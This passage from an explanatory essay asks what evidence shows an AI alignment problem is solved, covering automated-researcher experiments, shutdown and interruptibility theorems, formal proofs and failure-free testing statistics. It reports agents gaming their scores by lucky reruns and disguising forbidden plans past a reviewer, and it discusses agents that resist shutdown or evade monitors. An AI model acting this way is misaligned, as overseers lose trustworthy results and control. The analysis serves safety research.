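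A further experiment shows that a good result on a single hidden test can be misleading. One team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden test, which would normally suggest a general fix. But on the other two prompt-injection benchmarks from the main experiment, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark achieved almost no average improvement on the tests they had not seen.

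The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, while a judge model rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved on the untrained models in almost every comparison, over conversations of one, three and five turns, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the two methods had closed similar shares of their benchmark gaps.

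Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores brought little extra safety in these audits. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that the benchmarks may no longer provide useful signal, that such small models may have little room to improve, or that the gains may continue too slowly for the experiment to detect.

Another sycophancy run accepted only methods that a judge model rated as sufficiently novel. Its winner closed 34% of the benchmark gap, compared with 26% for the main run's winner. But in the audits it was less safe than the main run's winner and barely better than the untrained model.

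The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The researchers then ran a test closer to the April production test, which had produced disappointing results. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But this time the agent was optimising for the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

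### What the higher scores cost

A model can look safer by becoming less useful, for instance by refusing more requests. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following. With samples of 200 to 300 questions, this check could miss a drop of around ten points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the highest score in the table, also lost 10 points on school mathematics.

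Refusals were a bigger obstacle when agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best acceptable version closed 21.6% of the combined gap. Another closed 48%, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability rather than preserving it. The narrower wording fits the results better.

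### Human researchers and cheating agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea.

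The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People could not test or revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Beating a person's untested proposal shows that the agents' search is productive, but it is not evidence that the remaining failures are rare enough to ignore.

The agents also kept cheating, though less successfully than in April. After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions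 in their written reasoning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### What someone keeping a list could conclude

The August results support claims such as "this training method reduces lying under pressure in Gemma-2-2B, on these benchmarks and in these audits". That is useful progress, and the hidden tests and audits make it much more credible than the benchmark scores alone would. Concluding that deception needs no more research would also require evidence that the remaining failures are tolerable, that the tests cover the ways models deceive people, and that the improvement lasts. An audit score of 5.7 out of 10 is evidence against the first, and the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

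Reward hacking looks like the best candidate for closure because 96% of the gap was closed, but a closure based on that result could cover at most the small model and the kinds of test in the experiment. The agents that achieved the result were caught gaming their own scores in the same study, which shows that the hazard persists in a more capable model. Their behaviour doesn't show that the method fails, because their model had not received the new training.

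The agents' stopping rule would not work for declaring a problem closed either. They stopped when time ran out or their scores levelled off, which left about three quarters of the gap open on sycophancy. Scores may level off only because the agents have no new ideas to try, as the later run that reached 34% suggests.

The score of 0.97 on weak-to-strong supervision nearly settles the operational statement for two particular models and one kind of data. The entry should stay open because performance fell by half on code and the one method tried in production made no clear difference. Testing the method that scored 0.97 on a production model, with new data and a score the agents could not query, would provide much better evidence than raising the original score to 1.

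## What does a proof about an alignment problem settle?

Cheating is much harder with a mathematical proof than with a benchmark. Researchers can write a proof in a formal language and have a small program, a proof checker, examine every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects invalid attempts and the model has to try again. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, so proofs about alignment may also become easier to obtain.

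A correct proof establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, which no benchmark can do. But closing a listed problem also requires reasons to think that the statement captures the hazard and that the system people build satisfies the assumptions.

The coding agent that emptied a source file, rather than doing obvious damage, could still satisfy a theorem that it never deletes a file without permission. Emptying a file is not deleting it, so the theorem's statement doesn't cover the hazard. If the theorem also covered emptying files, its proof might still assume that files change only through the agent's own editing commands. If the agent can also run scripts, the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to it, because the mathematical model doesn't match the built system.

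*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of aligned agents. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to understand precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and precisely why the practical system should solve it. They thought the second task had to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, but that theorists could start on the first. They drew on Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without the concept of that tree.

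### Logical uncertainty

MIRI's agenda included logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person may know exactly what a program does at each step and still not know what it will output, because running it would take too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

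Soares and Fallenstein listed the problem because an advanced AI system would reason this way whenever it considered the consequences of a plan or of running a program, and people would need that reasoning to be reliable. They asked how a reasoner with limited time can approximate a consistent set of probabilities over all logical sentences, and what probabilities it should start from. Other researchers had already proved that no computer could approximate one attractive answer to the second question.

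*New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that MIRI researchers could get two desirable properties separately but struggled to get both at once. The first was respecting logical relationships between claims before proving any of them. The second was using statistics where no proof is available, such as giving a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) obtains both from a single condition. It treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A theorem prover slowly outputs new results over a series of days, while traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The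 reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

Many good properties follow because a reasoner without them would lose money. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, forever. A trader who held at most one share could buy at the low price, sell at the high price and gain at least 20 cents each time. The condition rules out unlimited profit at such small risk, so the prices of a logical inductor must converge. Similar arguments show that the final prices are logically consistent and that the reasoner learns to recognise patterns among provable sentences, often well before the theorem prover reaches them.

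Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that a computer can meet the condition. Each day, their algorithm pools a growing number of traders and gives each a budget to limit its losses. It then searches for prices at which the pool can make almost no profit. Traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, to guarantee that such prices exist. Otherwise, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents might have no stable price.

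This was a real advance, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. But Garrabrant and colleagues called it a partial solution, and two of its limits matter a great deal to whether the problem can be declared closed.

The guarantees concern the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from those days. It could therefore give absurd probabilities for the first million days and still satisfy the definition. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below $1, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. One could then find out whether a sentence is provable by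 searching for a proof while also watching for a price that was too low after its deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in the theories concerned, so no program can set those deadlines.

The other limit is that the algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compared their work with an earlier ideal theory of prediction, which no computer can run but resembles methods that work well in practice. They also left open how to direct the reasoner's effort towards a question that matters for a decision, how it should reason about what would follow if a true theorem were false, and how it could invent good new theories to explain old evidence.

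Someone keeping a list of open problems could reasonably remove the question of whether any computable method has these long-run properties. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes logical induction as "one answer" to how an agent should assign probabilities before proofs are available. The problem Soares and Fallenstein posed should stay on the list, because they wanted trustworthy reasoning in advanced systems, and a result about the limit of an impractical algorithm gives little information about how any deployed system will reason in the near term.

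### Learning not to avoid interruption

A second, more practical case is that people may need to stop an agent that is about to do something dangerous. If interruptions reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, model an interruption as a temporary change in how the agent acts. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, gives way to another policy that a person has chosen:

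actual policy = θI · (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) · (agent's own policy)

Here I, which lies between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ controls how often interruptions take effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, its own policy converges to the behaviour that would be best without any. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes the aim more simply as having the agent behave as if it expected never to be interrupted again.

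Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

In both, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

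Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, people stop the robot and bring it in. Suppose fetching a box is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, an interrupted trip is worth 0, γ is 1, and people interrupt half of the trips. Q-learning still values going outside at 10, because fetching the box remains the best action there. Sarsa averages over interrupted and completed trips and values going outside at 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

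Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that plain Sarsa is not. They also prove that a small change repairs Sarsa: the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a person has forced the agent to do something else. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, can approach 1 only slowly. If people always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn what fetching a box was worth.

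Deleting the interrupted episodes from the agent's experience would not work. Suppose an action leads to a good place half the time and a bad place half the time, and people interrupt only in the bad place. The remaining record then contains only good outcomes, so the action looks better than it is.

MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented the theorem as a new approach to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. But the theorem excludes several kinds of agent and some kinds of interruption.

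The model assumes that interruptions change only the agent's actions. If pressing the button also cuts the power and ends the supply of reward, that loss is part of how the world responds, and Q-learning will learn about it like any other loss. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an agent in a group can also learn from interruptions of the agents around it. They noted that the original definition does not extend naturally to this case and proposed a different one.

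The theorem also concerns what agents learn from repeated interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an ideal agent that no computer could run, in deterministic worlds, but their theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa cover particular update rules. A language model that has read about stop buttons could work out, before anyone has interrupted it, that someone may press one. The Q-learning proof doesn't rule this out. The theorem justifies closing the problem for agents that learn in the specified ways and face the specified kind of interruption, which excludes most of the agents people now worry about.

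### When the theorem is negative

Soares and Fallenstein stated a harder version, the shutdown problem. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. The agent also has to be useful the rest of the time.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why it is hard to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. One of these conditions is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

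A simple example shows why completeness causes trouble. Let P be an outcome in which someone presses the button, U an outcome in which nobody does and the agent earns its owner $10, and U+ the same as U except that the agent earns $11. A useful agent prefers U+ to U. If it is indifferent between U and P, and its preferences are consistent, it must prefer U+ to P. The agent can therefore be neutral about the button only when it values the outcomes with and without a press exactly equally, and an extra dollar in either outcome gives it a reason to interfere.

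A negative theorem of this kind can permanently close one version of a problem. There is no reason to keep looking for preferences that meet all of Thornley's conditions and also keep the agent neutral about the button. But the theorem doesn't remove the hazard, so the entry needs rewording. Thornley responded by giving up completeness, so that the agent would prefer U+ to U but have no preference between either of them and P. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent because a small improvement to one option need not make the agent prefer it. The new question is whether developers can train capable agents to have such preferences and keep them.

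Negative theorems also may not apply to real systems. Thornley's theorems describe agents with stable preferences of a certain form, and a language model's behaviour may be too inconsistent to fit that description. The theorems are a reason to expect trouble from competent agents that pursue goals over long periods, but they don't prove that a particular model will resist being switched off.

Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, used a different approach and obtained a positive result. The agent has five separate measures of value instead of one. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing the assigned task. The impact measure extends the one that Turner and colleagues proposed for side effects. The weights are far enough apart that success at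 the task can never make up for violating a higher priority. For example, if the agent can earn at most 1 point from the task and loses 10 for disabling the switch, it can never gain by disabling it.

This is compatible with Thornley's theorems because Nayebi's agent has a positive reason to leave the switch alone and is not required to be neutral. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a one-round game where it sees only part of the situation. For longer interactions, including those where the agent creates copies of itself, the theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned each measure with a small average error and plans almost optimally.

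Much of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions. Suppose the measure for keeping the switch available detects a cut wire but not an operator whom the agent has persuaded to go home. The average error may be tiny because such cases are rare in the training data, but an agent searching for ways to finish its task could make them common. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that an agent penalised for manipulation and deception might avoid the technical definitions of those words while still resisting correction. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general method can decide whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking it over a fixed, finite period is feasible.

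Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, rather than making it neutral about shutdown. Developers would place the system in a deliberately weak enclosure, with an off switch just outside and a much stronger enclosure around both. Any dangerous ability should also give the system an easy way to reach the switch. For example, visiting a certain public website could trigger shutdown, so a system that gained free internet access would use it to turn itself off. A system without dangerous abilities could not reach the switch and would work on its secondary goal of being helpful.

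Conitzer asks whether one could at least prove that adding this goal does no harm. In general one cannot, because an unexpectedly powerful system that stayed on might happen to benefit people. A proof would have to assume that people want any uncomfortably capable system shut down, which is a judgement about acceptable risk and can't be derived mathematically.

### Counterexamples as a standard

Some problems are too poorly understood for anyone to write down a useful theorem. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suggested another standard for such problems, under which a proposed solution fails if anyone can describe a plausible way it would go wrong.

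"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the picture looks normal after the diamond is gone. The predictor may contain information about the theft that never appears in the picture, and the problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using that information. People can check the reporter's answers only when they can tell what happened. In those cases, a reporter that honestly translates what the predictor has represented scores the same as one that works out what a human observer would believe. When a theft fools the observer, only the honest reporter answers correctly.

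The report proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes how it could produce the wrong reporter. If the builder suggests hiring experts to label harder cases, the breaker can reply that the reporter may learn to imitate the experts, and that some thefts will fool them too. The builder must change the method if the breaker's story is coherent and plausible, even if the breaker hasn't shown that the outcome is likely or built a system in which it happens.

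This standard can be stricter than an experiment, because a method that works on every current model still fails if the breaker can describe a plausible future model on which it would not work. But it is weaker than a proof in that it tests a method only against the objections people thought of, while a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has imagined. People can also disagree about what counts as plausible.

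A breaker, someone who looks for counterexamples, can attack the gaps that a proof leaves open. For example, the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible contains no error, but a breaker can still ask what happens when the interruption button cuts the power. Counterexamples are good evidence for keeping a problem open, but their absence supports closure only to the extent that capable people have tried hard to find them.

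### Proofs about software that people use

The case for proof is stronger when the theorem is about the built system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that harm is impossible or a bound on its probability.

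The plan makes both gaps explicit. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, the certificate will not cover it, and if the world model is wrong, a certified system may still cause harm. Engineers might write a good specification and world model for a chemical plant. It is far less clear how anyone would do so for an assistant that talks to millions of people, since the world model would have to predict how they respond to what they read.

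Ordinary software is easier to specify, and AI has greatly reduced the work of proving things about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. All of the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for crashes by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

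The team turned the existing tests into formal statements. A test can show that a program did not crash on the inputs someone tried, while the corresponding theorem is that the program exits normally on every input within the stated size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical program file of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

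These proofs leave relatively little room between the mathematics and the built system, because they concern the compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A proof about the source code that programmers write would also have to assume that the compiler translated it correctly. But the scope is still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions:

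- The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, and not every way of using the 123 libraries.
- They cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They hold in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead, which are harder to model. That limit may not last, since Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a comparable proof for a complete x86 program a week later. A more basic limit is the kind of property proved. An image library that never crashed but always returned the wrong picture would satisfy the no-crash theorem. Proving that software does the right thing requires a description of the right thing, which sometimes exists. For example, Claude also proved that the code for a widely used compression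 format in Linux matches the format's published standard.

No such standard exists for honesty or for respecting a user's wishes, so these methods will not soon prove that a language model is aligned. They could help with the software around a model. For example, the read-only email assistant mentioned earlier depends on code that blocks every attempt to send. Engineers could prove that this code blocks them all whatever the model outputs, which would close the problem of unauthorised email as long as the model had no other route to a mail server.

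### A correct proof of the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in what people choose to prove. Levine gives the example of an AI tool for proving inequalities that passes its tests, but then gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. The proof checker accepts the proof because it is valid, and the error is in the definition of what the tool was supposed to do.

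*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this a very good way to find bugs. But they don't think it shows that the code is correct, because a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification.

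The danger is greater in alignment because a weak statement can be much easier to prove and can sound just as good. "The agent never disables its off switch" might mean only that it never sends one particular command. An AI agent told to close the problem would have a strong incentive to choose that reading, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiments looked for easy ways to raise their scores. Before accepting the closure, reviewers should therefore go beyond the easier task of checking the proof. They should restate the theorem in ordinary language and look for harmful behaviour that it permits. If they find that an agent could satisfy the theorem and still talk its operator out of pressing the switch, the proof can be valid, but the problem must remain open.

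## How much failure-free use shows that a problem is gone?

People can watch an email agent work and count how often it sends unauthorised messages, without having to prove that it never does. If they find no cases, they have begun to show that the problem is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances the agent had to fail and on whether anyone would have noticed if it did.

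### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

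p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with no complications, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has not seen a particular complication in 100 operations can't rule out a rate of 3%. Similarly, an email agent that sent no unauthorised messages in 3,000 sessions could still send them in up to one session in 1,000.

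The 95% confidence behind this bound means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on how plausible various rates were beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that when the data may contain no failures, the conclusions are very sensitive to those prior assumptions.

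The bound is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. For example, someone who treats 3/n as the expected failure rate may keep paying for research on a problem that is already gone.

Even a very large sample without failures is weak evidence that a rare failure is gone. Suppose a chatbot does something disastrous once in ten million conversations. A million conversations will contain no such case about 90% of the time, so a clean result is likely even if the fault remains. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million, which is thirty times the true rate. At the true rate, a service with a billion conversations a day would still produce about 100 disasters daily.

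### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of them, the chance of a recorded failure in each use is d · p, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(d · n)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed if monitoring catches every failure | Clean uses needed if it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
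| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 30 billion |

Developers can estimate d by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor flags, although real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones. They can also compare the monitor with another source of reports. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months without finding a real case at the highest severity, and that its monitor had flagged every interaction employees separately reported. This suggests that d is high for failures employees would notice, but the comparison can't reveal failures that both employees and the monitor missed.

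If d is zero, no value of n gives a bound. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case close to this. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic models with a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. An empty log would therefore not have been evidence that no misuse had occurred, and Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to look for it.

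A log can also record every failure but leave out important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can't tell which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

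### How far a clean run shifts the odds

Another way to judge a clean record is to ask how much it should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harm at rate p, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate r · p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run from the unsafe model divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

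likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged.

Kaur sets r to 0.5 because claims to have halved a harm are common in safety reports. If p is 1%, a clean run of 458 prompts gives a ratio of 0.1. Someone who began with even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 9%. If p is 0.1%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77, and the same person would lower that probability only from 50% to about 44%.

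The formula also gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean test can meet a chosen standard of evidence:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N · (1 − r))

Here τ is the required likelihood ratio and N is the largest number of independent trials the tester can run. With 100,000 trials and r at 0.5, halving the odds (τ = 0.5) requires a harm rate above about one in 72,000. Reducing them tenfold (τ = 0.1) requires a rate above about one in 22,000. A clean test gradually becomes weaker evidence as harms become rarer, so at a rate just below p_min it still has some value, but not enough to meet the standard.

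To set τ, suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the odds start out even. Kaur shows that the failure-free run then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Comparing a harm rate p with half that rate is somewhat stricter than closing a problem requires. Testing whether a failure has disappeared means comparing p with zero, which roughly halves the number of trials needed. A tenfold shift at a 1% rate would then take about 230 prompts instead of 458. But 520 clean prompts at a 0.1% rate would still give a ratio of only 0.59, so small tests of rare harms provide weak evidence even under this more favourable comparison.

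#### What counts as an independent trial

Both the rule of three and Kaur's formula assume independent trials. This means that, for a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't make the same result more likely in another. Test prompts often break this assumption because their authors write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction:

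effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, a test with 520 prompts provides only about as much information as 153 independent ones. Real conversations also cluster, since one person may have hundreds of similar ones.

A skilled attacker who makes a hundred attempts, learning from each reply, has carried out only one independent trial, but that trial can still be strong evidence. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds nothing then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results for a harm rate of 0.1%.

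Searching harder can therefore be a better use of money than adding prompts, provided that testers know how well the search works. To find out, they have to try it on a model known to have the failure, and few developers publish the results of such trials. The resulting estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it recognises a test.

### The argument from aircraft software

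Engineers debated the limits of testing long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, some aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to show a failure probability close to this by running the software and waiting for failures.

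A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a single failure. By the rule of three, they would need about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this.

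Fixing bugs as they appear does not avoid the problem, because the remaining bugs are the ones that testing takes longest to reveal. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time. On that trend, reaching the target would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also examined redundant designs and good engineering practice. It concluded that combining these with testing supported stronger claims, but often still several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical uses required.

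#### Replies to the argument

Testing has become much easier since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. The doubt about the marking program is serious for AI systems, because the marker is often another language model.

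Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect. For example, by Butler and Finelli's own figures, the expected test time falls to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

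A more fundamental reply is that software may have no fault of the relevant kind at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) combines confidence in this possibility with a record of clean use. Let F be the probability that the software has no such fault, and q its failure rate if it does have one. Then:

chance of n uses without failure = F + (1 − F) · (1 − q)ⁿ

F is the probability that the software has no faults, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on each run. If F is 90%, the chance of avoiding failure never drops below 90%, however long people use the software. Failure-free use also raises F. If q is one in a million and the software runs three million times without failing, F rises from 90% to about 99.4%, because faulty software would have had only a 5% chance of doing so. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)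 explains that the possibility that software has no faults lets confidence keep growing, whereas without other evidence an assessor may be unable to rule out pessimistic explanations for a clean record.

The difficulty is justifying a high F. A proof could justify one for the code that stops an email assistant from sending messages. It is hard to see what could justify one for a language model, since nobody writes its behaviour line by line and nobody can yet inspect it to confirm that a fault is absent.

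Developers can also limit the harm from an early failure while they collect evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small initial deployment of autonomous vehicles expands only as its record of safe driving grows. However, each expansion still exposes more people to a risk that the record hasn't ruled out.

If a failure occurs, the developer will usually fix it and may want to restart the count of failure-free uses from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting is less conservative than keeping both the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assuming that the fix made no difference. AI developers patch their models often, and they face the same temptation to restart whenever a patch seems to have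 solved a problem.

### Misbehaviour in real traffic

Popular AI services get far more use than aircraft engineers could hope for. A service with a billion conversations a day would have three billion in three days. If the monitor were perfect, the conversations independent and the system unchanged, three days without a failure would lower the bound to one in a billion.

Real users also make requests that no test author thought of. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in deployment unless we assume something about how test prompts relate to real ones.

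In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehaviour by OpenAI's models using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To forecast how a new model would behave, they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. A separate model then graded the replies. After release, they graded the new model's real conversations the same way.

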